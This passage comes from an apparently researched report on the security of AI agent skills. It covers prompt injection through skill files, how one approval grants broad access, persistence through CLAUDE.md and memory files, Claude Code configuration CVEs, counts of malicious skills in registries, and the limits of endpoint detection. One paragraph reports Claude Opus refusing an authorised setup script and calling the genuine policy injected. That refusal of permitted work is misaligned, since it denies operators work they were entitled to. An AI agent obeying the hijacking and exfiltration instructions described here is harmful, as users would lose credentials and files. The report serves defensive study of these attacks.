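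A skill's place in this order is not obvious. The specification assigns no rank to a skill's contents, although Li and colleagues state that it puts an active skill at operator level, the rank of the company that deploys the agent and writes its system prompt. The Agent Skills developer guide doesn't assign a rank either. It describes delivering the skill's body as a file the model reads, as the result of a special tool, or as text the harness inserts when the user names the skill.

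Actual products use all of these. In Anthropic's original description, Claude reads the body with an ordinary file command, which would make it tool output. TanStack's framework documentation, *Portable Agent Skills*, describes a special tool that returns the body. In the Claude Code session captured in October 2025, the catalogue was in a tool's description, and the body arrived as ordinary text in a message labelled as the user's. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, initially shows the model only the description of a SKILL.md skill, but also supports an older format whose full text goes into the system prompt.

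*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how six current coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, construct their context. The agents place the descriptions of installed skills at system level and the body of an invoked skill at user level. Li and colleagues' claim is therefore roughly right for the description, but too strong for the body in most current agents. Even at user level, the model may give a stranger's text the same weight as the user's own request.

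An instruction's rank can affect whether an agent follows it. He and colleagues found that when the harness presented harmful text at a higher level, agents often followed it even though they had previously rejected it. *SKILL-INJECT* offers weaker evidence of the same effect. When the attacker could also add a sentence to the skill's description, the average attack success rate across three models rose from 38.7% to 52.8%. With a warning in place, it rose from 26.1% to 43.7%. The description ranks higher than the body, but it also comes earlier and let the attacker make the same point twice, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

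Developers could give skill text a lower rank, but skills need some authority to work. According to He and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's rules for its models give tool output no authority to issue instructions by default. A model that applied this rule strictly to skills would read the presentation skill and ignore its layout advice. Something with a higher rank therefore has to tell the model to follow skills, as the tool description in Claude Code does. This gives the model permission to follow the whole file, including the backup line.

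A hierarchy also only settles conflicts between instructions, and many injections don't create one. The user who wanted new sales figures never prohibited a backup, so the backup line violates no higher-ranked instruction. A company can create the conflict by adding a rule to the system prompt. *SKILL-INJECT* tested this with its warnings, and the results ranged from a large improvement for GPT-5.2 to almost none for Gemini 3 Pro.

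Models can also reject a genuine policy. When the researchers explicitly approved the contextual instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 followed only 1.4% of them, compared with 26.6% when there was no policy. In one run, the user asked for a new code repository, and the skill called for a setup script that would connect it to an outside server. Although the policy in the system prompt authorised this, Opus created the repository but refused to run the script, and described the policy as malicious text "injected to appear authoritative". The researchers suspect that an insistent approval made the model more suspicious. They tried other ways of introducing and closing the policy, but none reliably got Opus to accept it.

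## How one approval becomes lasting access

A harmful instruction does damage only if the harness lets the agent carry it out. Users often grant much of that permission in a single decision, when they install a skill or agree to run it, based on little more than a short description.

### The consent gap

Security researchers use the term consent gap for the difference between what a user thinks a skill may do and what installing it lets the agent do. Li and colleagues define it with two sets of actions. $A$ contains everything the agent can do with its tools, such as reading and writing files, opening network connections and starting programs. $D$ contains only the actions that the skill declares, either in its description or in the optional fields of its header. The gap consists of the actions in $A$ that are not in $D$:

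$$A \setminus D$$

Suppose a user installs a skill with the description "Converts images between PNG, JPEG and GIF". The agent has a shell, access to the user's files and a network connection.

| Action | Can the agent do it? (in $A$) | Does the skill declare it? (in $D$) |
|---|---|---|
| Read the image the user chose | Yes | Yes |
| Save a converted copy | Yes | Yes |
| Read the user's other documents | Yes | No |
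| Send a file to an outside server | Yes | No |
| Delete or encrypt files | Yes | No |
| Edit the agent's own instruction files | Yes | No |

The last four rows make up the gap. If the user installed a calendar skill instead, the right-hand column would change but the middle one would not, because $A$ depends on the agent and its settings. The gap is therefore the same whether or not the converter is malicious.

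Closing the gap does not by itself make the agent safe, because an author could close it by declaring every action in the table, leaving the agent as powerful as before. Limiting the damage requires making $A$ smaller, for example by isolating the agent from most of the user's files.

The notation simplifies in two ways. First, $D$ comes from ordinary English, so nobody can list its members exactly. Converting an image clearly includes reading it, but may or may not include downloading a conversion program. Second, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a user who reads all of SKILL.md before installing the skill knows more than $D$ contains.

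Whether users must confirm individual actions after installing a skill depends on the product, however, so Li and colleagues go too far when they state that installation grants all of $A$ with no such confirmation. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings still govern every tool that a skill hasn't pre-approved, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*. A user with cautious settings would get a prompt before the agent ran an upload command.

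But the user can approve a command without knowing everything it will do. If the converter's author put the upload inside the conversion script, the user would only be asked to run that script, which is what they would expect from an image converter.

### Cato Networks' ransomware demonstration

In *From Productivity Boost to Ransomware Nightmare*, Cherny (2025), a researcher at the network security company Cato Networks, describes adding one function to GIF Creator, an open-source skill published by Anthropic. The function looked like a finishing step for the completed GIF, but it downloaded and ran another script. In the final test, this launched MedusaLocker, a real strain of ransomware, which encrypted files in the test environment. Cherny reports that a single approval covered the whole sequence, with no further prompt or warning.

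Claude had reviewed the code inside the skill before running it. Neither Claude nor the user could review the code that the skill downloaded later, as Axios' *Researchers trick Claude plug-in into deploying ransomware* (2025) explains. But the code they could inspect included a function that fetches a program from the internet and runs it, which is a familiar warning sign in code review. Cherny relied on the function's ordinary appearance to get it through.

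The downloaded script needed no separate approval because the harness didn't start it. Once a harness launches a program, the operating system normally lets that program launch others with the same user's rights. An installer or a software package could do the same, so this step depends little on the skill format. Skills add a new way to reach this step, because an agent may choose and run the skill's script when the user asked only for a GIF.

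Cherny reported the problem to Anthropic on 30 October 2025, two weeks after the company announced skills, and published her account on 2 December. Anthropic replied that it designed skills to execute code, that it warns users first, and that it is "the user's responsibility to only use and execute trusted Skills". Cherny agreed that skills need to run code but objected to how far the initial approval extends. Anthropic's warning is accurate, but it says only that Claude may use the skill's instructions, code or files. This is true of every skill, so the warning can't help users tell a safe skill from a dangerous one.

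The attack took place in a controlled environment and had no victims. Li and colleagues obscure this by listing it as an incident and referring to "users" who approved the skill. Cherny doesn't mention whether the test machine had antivirus software, which might have recognised a known strain of ransomware. The single run she describes shows how much one approval can cover, but it doesn't test her claim that an approved skill keeps its permissions.

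### Why the approval lasts

The approval lasts mainly because the skill's folder stays on the computer. While the folder is there, every new session includes the skill in its catalogue, and the format doesn't require anyone to approve it again. In Claude Code, a skill in the user's personal folder loads in every project on the machine, so a converter someone installed for holiday photos is also available when they work on the company accounts.

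Users currently also have to accept or reject a skill as a whole, whether it will read one picture or erase a disk. Li and colleagues propose separate permissions like those on a phone, where the user grants access to the camera, contacts and location individually. Approval also isn't tied to a particular version of the skill's text, so it can still apply after the content changes.

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't withdraw the approval. In the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, which was a real attack, unlike Cherny's test, the hosting platforms took down the malicious listings and repositories within twelve hours of notification. But according to Li and colleagues, copies remained on the machines of people who had already installed the skill, and the format has no way to revoke them.

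Some effects of a skill end much sooner. Anthropic specifies how long each lasts in Claude Code:

| Effect of the skill | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Permission to use its pre-approved tools without asking | Until the user's next message |
| The text of SKILL.md in the context window | For later turns of the session, although a summary of a long conversation may shorten or drop it |
| Hooks, which are commands the harness runs automatically at set points | The rest of the session |
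| The skill's place in the catalogue | Until someone deletes or disables it |

A skill can define hooks, which the harness runs without the model deciding whether to. For example, a hook might tidy up the code after every edit. Once the user or the model invokes the skill, the harness keeps running its hooks even after the conversation has moved on.

Deleting the skill mid-session has a limited effect for a similar reason. Claude Code removes it from the list of available skills, but text already in the conversation stays there.

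### What the allowed-tools field does

The header's optional allowed-tools field appears to offer a way to narrow the consent gap. Microsoft describes its contents as "pre-approved tools the skill may use", which could mean either that the skill may use only these tools or that it may use them without asking.

Red Hat interprets the field as a limit on the tools a skill can use and recommends it as a way to reduce the damage from prompt injection. In Claude Code, the field instead pre-approves the listed tools. If the image converter lists only a tool for reading files, Claude can read files without asking for permission during the turn in which the user or the model invokes the skill. Every other tool, including the shell, remains available under the user's normal settings, so the field expands what the agent can do unsupervised.

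In other products, the same line can restrict a skill's access. Docker's agent can run a skill in a separate sub-agent, which inherits only the main agent's tools that match the list, so the converter could read files but not use the shell. Docker also documents this restriction for sub-agent skills fetched from GitHub. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, ignores the line and gives the skill whatever tools the application provides.

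Li and colleagues worry that a user may install a skill because its tool access is restricted, then run it in a product that ignores the restriction. They count Claude Code among the products that honour it. Anthropic warns in its documentation of a different problem, that a skill can "grant itself broad tool access". A malicious author has every reason to use the field that sets the restriction to grant the skill more access.

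This warning matters most for skills that arrive inside a downloaded project. Claude Code applies their pre-approvals even when someone runs it non-interactively in a folder they have never marked as trusted. Anthropic therefore advises users to check the pre-approval field before running Claude Code on a project. Organisations can also block these pre-approvals with a central setting.

Claude Code has another field, disallowed-tools, that does remove tools until the user's next message. It isn't part of the shared standard, and a skill that contains it can't be uploaded to Anthropic's claude.ai service. It is also a poor defence against malicious skills, because the attacker writes the header and can leave the field out.

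A binding version of allowed-tools would avoid much of this difficulty. An attacker could still request every tool, but the user would have reason to ask why an image converter needed a network connection. If the skill requested fewer tools, the harness would block the rest. The current specification requires neither a complete list nor enforcement, so a user can't rely on the field without knowing which product will run the skill.

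### Instructions that outlive the skill

An attack is persistent if its effect outlasts the session or the removal of the skill that caused it. Ordinary text files make this possible, because many agents keep standing instructions in files that the harness loads at the start of each session. Programmers use AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md to record a project's conventions, such as how to run its tests. Other files describe the agent's identity or store what it should remember.

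Suppose the image converter instructs the agent to add a line to the project's CLAUDE.md that requires backing up every finished document to an outside address. If the harness permits the edit, the agent makes it with the same tool it uses for any other file. The user deletes the converter a week later, but the line remains in CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads into the context window at the start of the next session. As Li and colleagues point out, the agent has no way to tell whether the user or a skill wrote the line.

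The agent opened the converter skill only for requests about images, but it receives the line in CLAUDE.md whatever the user asks for. If a team keeps the file in a shared repository, the line can also affect colleagues who never installed the skill.

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from a software security organisation whose guidance is widely used, describes two versions of this attack. In one, a skill writes a backdoor into SOUL.md, an agent's identity file, where it remains after the user uninstalls the skill. In the other, a skill plants instructions in MEMORY.md for future sessions. OWASP presents both as attack scenarios, separately from its real-world evidence. None of the seven incidents that Li and colleagues analyse involved a poisoned memory file either. They support this category with a warning from Snyk and an earlier experiment, in which text planted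 in an agent's knowledge base altered its behaviour in many later sessions. The mechanism is simple enough to take seriously, but this evidence doesn't establish that attackers have used it through skills.

Legitimate skills can leave instructions behind too. Claude Code includes a skill called verify that checks whether a change to a program works. If it has to find out how to start the program, it can write the steps into a new skill in the project folder, where later sessions and other agents will follow them. A lasting instruction written by an agent therefore isn't necessarily malicious, and the agent may not treat a request to write one as unusual.

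A malicious skill that becomes part of a recurring task could run again without a new request from the user. Anthropic's desktop application can run scheduled tasks on the user's machine, and these load the user's personal skills. Claude Code can also prompt the model to run certain project skills before each code commit, except when the changes affect only documentation or tests. Li and colleagues don't list scheduled tasks as a separate route to persistence, and none of their incidents used one, so this risk is an inference from how the features work.

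### Altered configuration and the Claude Code vulnerabilities

Configuration files are a more dependable route because the harness acts on them directly, and the model may have no chance to refuse. A changed setting might pre-authorise a dangerous command or add a hook. It would then affect all of the agent's later work wherever the setting applies, even if the skill that changed it had been removed.

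*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), by researchers at the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in Claude Code that let attackers exploit such settings. In each case the attacker put a malicious configuration file, not a skill, in a code repository and waited for someone to download the project and open it in Claude Code. Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before the researchers published on 25 February 2026.

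The first flaw concerned hooks in a project's settings file. Claude Code asked users whether they trusted the project and warned that it might execute files with their permission. Hooks ran as soon as the user agreed, without the further prompt that Donenfeld and Vanunu expected and that ordinary shell commands required. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, which still leaves the decision to the user.

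The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, didn't require the user to accept anything. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws.) The settings file could approve MCP servers on the user's behalf, and Claude Code then ran the commands that start those servers before the user could read the trust question. An attacker could use this to take control of the machine. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no MCP server could start before the user gave approval.

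CVE-2026-21852 exposed the user's API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer to Anthropic's service. A project's settings could change where Claude Code sent its requests, each of which included the key. Claude Code began sending them before the user had answered the trust question. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an attacker with a stolen key could read, add and delete files in a team's shared workspace. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before sending any requests.

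Published accounts differ on which flaws CVE-2025-59536 covers. Li and colleagues assign it to both the hook flaw and the MCP flaw, but Check Point's timeline links it to the MCP flaw alone. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* uses the same numbering as Check Point, and gives the hook and MCP flaws a severity score of 8.7 out of 10 and the key theft 5.3. Li and colleagues also state that the hooks ran before any trust question appeared, which Check Point's own account contradicts.

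Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated these attacks themselves and report no use of them against real victims. Li and colleagues accept that both CVEs came from defects in Claude Code, and that another agent could follow the skill specification without having them. The specification itself permits the consent gap, however, because it lets skill authors declare as little as they like. A product can still narrow the gap with its own restrictions, as Docker's does for some skills.

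Anthropic's fixes deal with what happens before a user trusts a project. But the agent may already be running a malicious skill in a project the user trusted long ago. Whether the skill can change the agent's settings then depends on the permissions that protect the settings files and on whether anything checks those files for unexpected changes.

### Removing the skill and removing its effects

Ordinary malware persists by arranging for the operating system to start it again, for example as a startup program, a background service or a scheduled task. If a security tool deletes the program but misses the startup entry, the entry usually has nothing left to run. But if a skill has written a line into CLAUDE.md, the agent can still follow that line after the user deletes the skill. The only program that needs to start is the agent, which the user chose to install.

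Persistence through text is weaker than a trojan in other respects. The planted instruction has no effect while the agent is closed. When the agent is running, the instruction works only if the model follows it, and the model may refuse each time. A user who finds the instruction can easily remove it by opening the file and deleting the sentence. A trojan can run continuously without relying on a language model, and its author may have worked hard to hide it.

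The ClawHavoc attackers used skills to deliver conventional malware, including a Windows trojan. Deleting the skill would not remove a program it had already installed, or recover stolen passwords and keys, which a thief can use until their owner changes them.

Claude Code can synchronise skills from a user's claude.ai account. Anthropic warns that if the user deletes one of these skills from the computer but leaves it enabled in the account, the next synchronisation will download it again.

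## What malicious skills found in public registries contain

Published estimates of the share of public skills that are dangerous range from about one in 600 to more than one in four, mainly because researchers counted different things. A skill is malicious if its author built it to do harm. It is vulnerable if it has a weakness that could lead to harm, such as careless handling of passwords, whatever the author intended.

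### Vulnerable skills

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short entries, non-English skills and skills whose code repositories no longer existed, leaving 31,132. Their automated system found at least one vulnerability in 8,126, or 26.1% of the analysed skills.

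The system first searched each skill's instructions and scripts for suspicious patterns, using fixed rules and ready-made classifiers. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each candidate in full and classified it. To test the system, two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 vulnerable. The system found 52 of the 63 and wrongly flagged eight others.

Those are respectable results for detecting vulnerabilities, but the paper's definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate attacks, careless programming and patterns that could enable harm unintentionally. The system couldn't reliably tell these apart. In a smaller sample that the researchers sorted by category, the most common problem was relying on outside software without specifying a version, which could let in a later, compromised release. This is poor practice, but many honest programmers do it. Skills for security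 testing also raised the overall rate, because their normal work looks dangerous. Without them, the rate was 24.8%.

According to the abstract, 5.2% of the skills, or about 1,600, had high-severity patterns "strongly suggesting malicious intent". But the paper's definition of high severity also includes patterns that only create an immediate risk, such as reading a stored access token or downloading and running a script. A legitimate deployment tool might do both.

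ESET, a security company, also found that many more skills could harm their users than actually do. A third of the skills it analysed communicate over the internet without checks or limits, and 23% execute commands, but fewer than 1% send the data they gather to an outside destination. ESET considers most of the skills with risky behaviour safe in their current version.

### Confirmed malicious skills

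In January 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues returned to the same two registries to find out which skills were actually malicious (*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study. They counted a skill as malicious if it did something on a list of harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials, running remote code or manipulating the agent, and if the way it was built suggested intent rather than a bug.

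The number of suspects fell sharply at each stage:

| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Listed in the two registries | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Set off at least one alarm when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

The researchers ran all 4,287 candidates in isolated containers with fake API and SSH keys, and recorded their network traffic, file access and system calls. They flagged a skill for manual review if, for example, it sent the fake keys to an outside server or contacted a domain that its documentation didn't mention. Two researchers then independently examined each flagged skill's logs and code. About four in five flagged skills did not meet their standard for malice.

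The second study casts doubt on the earlier paper's 5.2%. It searched about three times as many skills but confirmed only 157 as malicious, a tenth of the number that the earlier paper had flagged a month before for strong signs of malicious intent.

The true number of malicious skills is probably higher than 157. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern, and each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. The alarms also responded to outward signs such as network connections, hidden code and attempts to gain administrator rights, so a skill that only made the agent give its user false answers would not have set them off.

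After the researchers reported their findings, 93.6% of the 157 skills disappeared within 30 days. This is some evidence that their verdicts were correct, but a platform may remove a reported skill as a precaution, so it is weaker than the independent confirmation they claim.

### Why the rates differ

Security companies have published several other counts. In *Technical Report*, a Snyk study, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in early February, all from ClawHub. ESET had identified more than 3,000 by May, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The largest count is in VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), which summarises an analysis of skills submitted to its scanning service. All three companies produced their own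 figures, and each sells security products or belongs to a company that does.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from the same registries, January 2026 | Malicious skills, confirmed by test runs and manual review | 157 (0.16%) |
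| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mainly from ClawHub, February 2026 | Malicious skills, confirmed by manual review | 76 (1.9%) |
| ESET, reported by Help Net Security | Almost 900,000, May 2026 | Skills that ESET classed as malicious | Over 3,000 (about 0.3%) |
| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted skills, October 2026 | Skills that its automated analysis classed as malicious | 6,637 (18.5%) |

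VirusTotal's 18.5% describes the skills it received and is not an estimate for any registry. People often send a file to VirusTotal because they already suspect it, which raises the rate, while ClawHub sends every skill it publishes, which probably lowers it. The sample also has gaps. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷*, a Chinese news report on research by AIR Security, nobody had submitted the malicious files from a campaign called TrojanPony to VirusTotal by late November, although the campaign had been running since July.

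The registries also differ in how they get skills. ClawHub accepts uploads directly from publishers, while Skills.rest and skillsmp.com mostly index what people have already put on GitHub. The Snyk researchers scanned ClawHub just after the ClawHavoc attackers had added hundreds of skills, and they also used a historical copy that included deleted skills. Liu, Wang and colleagues had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories were gone, and they acknowledge that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among those.

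The date of a scan matters because the registries have grown so quickly. As of March 2026, ESET had scanned 60,000 skills and found about 600 malicious ones. By May, it had scanned fifteen times as many skills and found five times as many malicious ones, so the rate fell from about 1% to 0.3%. Either the count or the rate would be misleading on its own. Even together, they are weak evidence of whether attackers became more active, because ESET was searching a much larger collection.

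Some of the variation comes from the detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues flagged 26.1% of the skills in their sample, while the first stage of the follow-up study flagged only 4.4% in the same registries a month later. Results can also vary with a single detector. When Liu and Wang's team ran their language model three times on the same candidates, the results were identical in 94.5% of cases, and rewording the model's instructions lowered the agreement to 91.0%. The team estimated the true rate of vulnerable skills at 23% to 30%.

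Snyk's detectors found at least one critical issue in 534 skills, or 13.4%. The researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills, but that is a minimum because they didn't have time to review every flagged skill by hand. Koi Security had counted 341 malicious skills on the same registry a few days earlier. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports the verdicts of three kinds of scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills but doesn't estimate how many are malicious.

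Companies also disagree about whom a malicious skill has to harm. Palmer (2026) explains in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* that ESET's findings include skills that their creators openly offer to attackers. The person who installs such a skill knows what it does, and the victims are other people. VirusTotal's total includes some harmless demonstrations, such as a skill that only opens the computer's calculator to prove that a hidden instruction works.

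Copies can inflate any of these counts. The Snyk researchers removed repeated versions of a skill but counted it again if someone republished it under a new name or account. They traced more than 40 skills to one party that generated them automatically. In the January study, a single actor was responsible for about 85 of the 157 confirmed cases (54.1%). Of the 487 code repositories that AIR Security linked to TrojanPony, 413 were surviving copies of its malicious skills. Copies matter because users may come across any one of them, but the number of malicious skills doesn't show how many attackers there are.

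These rates don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill, because people don't choose skills at random. The Snyk researchers also scanned the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh and found no critical issues in any of them. But popularity offers limited protection, because attackers can inflate download counts, and the researchers had seen malicious skills with many downloads.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

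Liu, Chen and colleagues sorted the 157 malicious skills in their study by how they worked. They checked whether pairs of attack techniques appeared in the same skill more or less often than chance would predict, and found two groups of techniques. Skills that used techniques from one group tended not to use techniques from the other.

Some malicious skills, which the researchers call data thieves, collect API keys, passwords and other credentials and send them to the attacker, typically using remote scripts or disguised code. Attackers have long hidden similar programs in software packages. In a data thief, the agent's main role is to start the program that steals the credentials.

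Agent hijackers are skills that manipulate the agent's decisions. Their instructions are meant to override the user's request or the system prompt, get around safety rules, or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. The agent does the harm with its own tools, so a hijacker may not need to contain a program.

Most of the confirmed malicious skills combined several techniques. The researchers found an average of about four per skill, usually spread over three stages of an attack, such as finding credentials, running code and sending data out. They argue that this suggests planning, because a programmer would be unlikely to produce such a sequence through carelessness. One skill was a working calculator, but its script also gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine.

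The calculator's remote access is a shadow feature, the paper's term for a capability missing from a skill's public documentation. Shadow features appeared in all of the most advanced attacks and none of the simplest. In several skills, attackers had also already begun to exploit the agent platform's own hooks and permission settings, which let a skill act without approval.

One attacker was behind 54.1% of the 157 skills and used a template to imitate well-known brands. Any statistic about these skills therefore partly reflects that template, and the balance between the two types could be quite different in another registry.

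### Text, code or both

The Snyk study found much more mixing of text and code. Its malicious-code detector flagged all 76 confirmed malicious skills, and its prompt-injection detector flagged 91% of them, or about 69. According to the study, the text prepares the agent to accept a program that a person would normally reject, and the program does things that text alone cannot.

Different definitions of prompt injection probably explain much of the disagreement between Snyk and Liu, Chen and colleagues. Snyk's detector counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, which includes fake installation guides like those in ClawHavoc. Liu, Chen and colleagues looked for narrower patterns, such as instructions that try to override the user's. Snyk could therefore class a skill as a combined attack when Liu, Chen and colleagues would class it as a data thief.

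The Snyk researchers also interpret "code" broadly. They describe three main techniques, all of which begin in the written instructions: a link to malware that the agent is supposed to install, a disguised command that sends out the user's data, and a request to switch off security settings. At least two of the 76 skills had, in the report's words, "no malicious action per se", but they made the agent add hidden characters to all its messages and tried to weaken its safety rules. The 100% figure therefore means that every skill triggered the code detector, not that every folder contained a harmful script.

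VirusTotal's results look like the opposite. It found no malicious code in 62% of its 6,637 malicious skills, because their creators had written the attack as plain-language instructions in the documentation. Attackers hid instructions from a person reading the file in only 90 of the 6,637 skills (1.4%), for example by placing them in text that a web page doesn't display. In most of the others, a reader who opened the files could have seen the harmful part, although the attacker might have made it look routine.

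Some of VirusTotal's examples never involve a malicious program. One skill looks up health statistics from the World Health Organization, but instructs the agent to report zero whenever the user asks about malaria in Nigeria. Another helps users write sales emails, but has the agent send a hidden copy of each one, along with the user's research spreadsheet, to an outside address. The agent can do this with the same email tool it uses for the legitimate messages. Fourteen skills, including one for querying a blockchain, contain a line for registering the agent with an outside hub.

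Other skills try to change the agent's later behaviour. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) warned in February of skills that "quietly reprogram what an agent will do next time it wakes up". One of the October examples instructs the agent to record in its memory file that it has unread replies on a website for agents, which gives it a reason to return there in later sessions. Another tries to plant a slogan that the agent would add to every response. These skills are better evidence of attempted persistence through memory files than the hypothetical scenarios in OWASP's list, though VirusTotal reports no victims. It also gives no total for such skills, because many legitimate ones mention memory files too.

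But a skill without malicious code can still cause an agent to run malware. In another of VirusTotal's examples, a checklist for reviewing the security of code instructs the agent to download a program from an outside server and run it. The same command appeared in six other skills. The ClawHavoc skills also kept their malware outside the skill folder.

VirusTotal's 62% therefore measures only how often attackers leave malicious code out of the skill itself. None of these studies measures how many attacks use no malicious code at all. To find out, researchers would have to follow each instruction to its end, including whatever it downloads, and an attacker may have taken the download offline by the time they look.

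The campaigns that investigators have traced in full usually delivered conventional malware. Acronis, another security company, identified more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills that delivered trojans, cryptocurrency miners and infostealers, as reported in Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). TrojanPony's skills were working copies of popular ones that also installed a credential-stealing trojan on Windows. Such campaigns are easier to find than purely textual attacks because malware leaves files and network connections that investigators can link. A skill that changes a health statistic leaves neither, so textual attacks may be more common than the traced campaigns suggest.

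Most harmless skills also consist only of text. In the December 2025 sample, 88.5% had no scripts. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of containing a vulnerability. But a user who avoided them would exclude only about one skill in nine and could still install any of the text-only attacks that VirusTotal describes.

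## What endpoint security tools see when an agent follows a skill

Most of the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October analysis contained no malicious code. Security software on the user's machine may therefore have no harmful program to find in the skill folder, and can catch the attack only by monitoring what the agent does or downloads.

Suppose a web developer asks a coding agent to publish a new version of a website. The agent loads a deployment skill from a public registry. Following the skill's instructions, it opens the project's .env file, a text file where programmers commonly keep passwords and API keys, and then contacts a server. A legitimate skill would have the agent use one of the keys to log in to the hosting company, while a malicious one would have it send the whole file to the skill's author. In both cases, the company has approved the agent, and the agent runs under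 the developer's own account.

Companies usually rely on several controls to catch a theft like this, and each makes a different assumption about what an attack looks like.

| Control | What it inspects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Files and running programs | Malware resembles something already known |
| Application allowlisting | Programs about to start | Approved programs are safe to run |
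| EDR | Processes, file activity and connections | Attacks look different from normal work |
| Network filtering and data-loss prevention | Destinations and outgoing content | Bad destinations and sensitive data are recognisable |
| Audit logs | Recorded actions | The log covers the action and gives enough context to judge it |

### Known files and approved programs

Antivirus software would probably find nothing wrong in the deployment case. SKILL.md is a text file, .env belongs to the developer, and the agent can send data with a standard program already on the machine. An antivirus company could add a malicious SKILL.md to its list of known threats, but a reworded copy would not match exactly.

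VirusTotal documented this gap in a ClawHavoc skill called Yahoo Finance. No antivirus engine flagged the package, which contained almost no code. But its instructions led Mac users to a program that 16 engines did flag, and several engines also detected the Windows version. VirusTotal concluded that "the malware is the workflow". That describes the package fairly, but the workflow ended with an ordinary infostealer that antivirus software could detect. Registry scanners couldn't inspect the Windows version because it was in a password-protected archive, but a victim's computer had to unpack it, which gave antivirus software on that computer another chance to detect it.

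Application allowlisting checks whether a program may start, usually by its publisher's digital signature, its location or its fingerprint. The agent, the shell and the upload program would all be on the developer's allowlist. The skill's instructions don't need to be on it because they aren't a program. Canale and Soulis (2026) point out in *Detecting Shadow AI* that many agents run inside other legitimate software, such as a code editor or the Python interpreter. A valid signature identifies the publisher of that software but not what the agent is using it for.

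An allowlist can still stop an unapproved infostealer, even one that no antivirus company has seen before. A company could also apply the list to scripts, which would block an unknown script in a skill folder. But coding agents routinely write and run new scripts, so a strict rule would block much of what the developer wants from the agent. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes a similar problem. Sophos' security software blocked agents from running programs with a low reputation, meaning that few other customers used them or little was known about them. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious.

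### Behaviour that fits both an attack and normal work

EDR can record events that antivirus and allowlisting miss. In the deployment case, it could record that the agent started a shell and that a program started by the shell contacted a server. It might also record that .env was opened, although many products log only selected file reads because programs read files constantly. These events would be evidence of theft if the skill were malicious, but an honest deployment could produce the same events.

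Canale and Soulis explain the underlying problem in their work on finding AI agents that employees use without approval. They divide the traces of a running program $p$ into behaviour, $\beta(p)$, and identity, $\iota(p)$:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

Behaviour includes the processes a program starts and the timing of its connections. Identity includes the program's name, its publisher and the services it contacts. Two programs $a$ and $b$ are behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A detector $f$ that uses only behaviour has to treat twins alike:

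$$\beta(a) = \beta(b) \implies f(a) = f(b)$$

A detector that can't distinguish an agent from an ordinary automation script will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the script. Canale and Soulis tested this on one Windows workstation with synthetic agents and matched harmless programs. Two simple rules, which checked whether a program had an outside connection and had also started a shell, flagged every harmless program. Their own detector flagged none of them, because it also checked whether the connection went to a known AI service.

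Skills make the problem harder because an honest and a malicious deployment skill can run in the same agent, so the software's identity matches as well as its behaviour. The only difference may be the server they contact, and even that can disappear if both use the same popular hosting service. The test doesn't measure how well commercial EDR works, because its two rules were deliberately simple. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that finer details, such as the timing between a model's response and the next command, might distinguish some twins.

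Over seven days in June 2026, Sophos recorded coding agents on customers' Windows computers triggering rules it had written to catch attackers. Attempts to access credentials made up 56.2% of the hits on rules that block an action, counted per machine. This figure doesn't show how often an agent triggers a rule.

One of the blocked actions came from a browser-control skill in GStack, a widely used collection of skills. The skill used a Windows scripting tool to decrypt data that the browser had stored securely. Sophos considered this almost certainly harmless but defended the block because thieves do the same thing. A malicious skill that tried to steal browser credentials this way would presumably have triggered the same rule.

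The .env file is harder to protect because it is plain text in a folder where the agent is supposed to work. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, an account of how the software company monitors its own developers' agents, notes that agents read .env files "constantly" to find connection settings. Elastic suggests learning how often this normally happens on each machine. If a machine usually has four such reads a day, 20 reads in an hour of .env files outside the current project would be worth investigating. A skill that stole one file from the current project would add only one read.

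Even a set of serious alerts may not establish what happened. In a separate investigation, Elastic examined a developer's Mac running Claude Code with some permission prompts disabled. On 23 July 2026, shells started by the agent logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and downloaded spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel that made a program on the Mac reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep it running.

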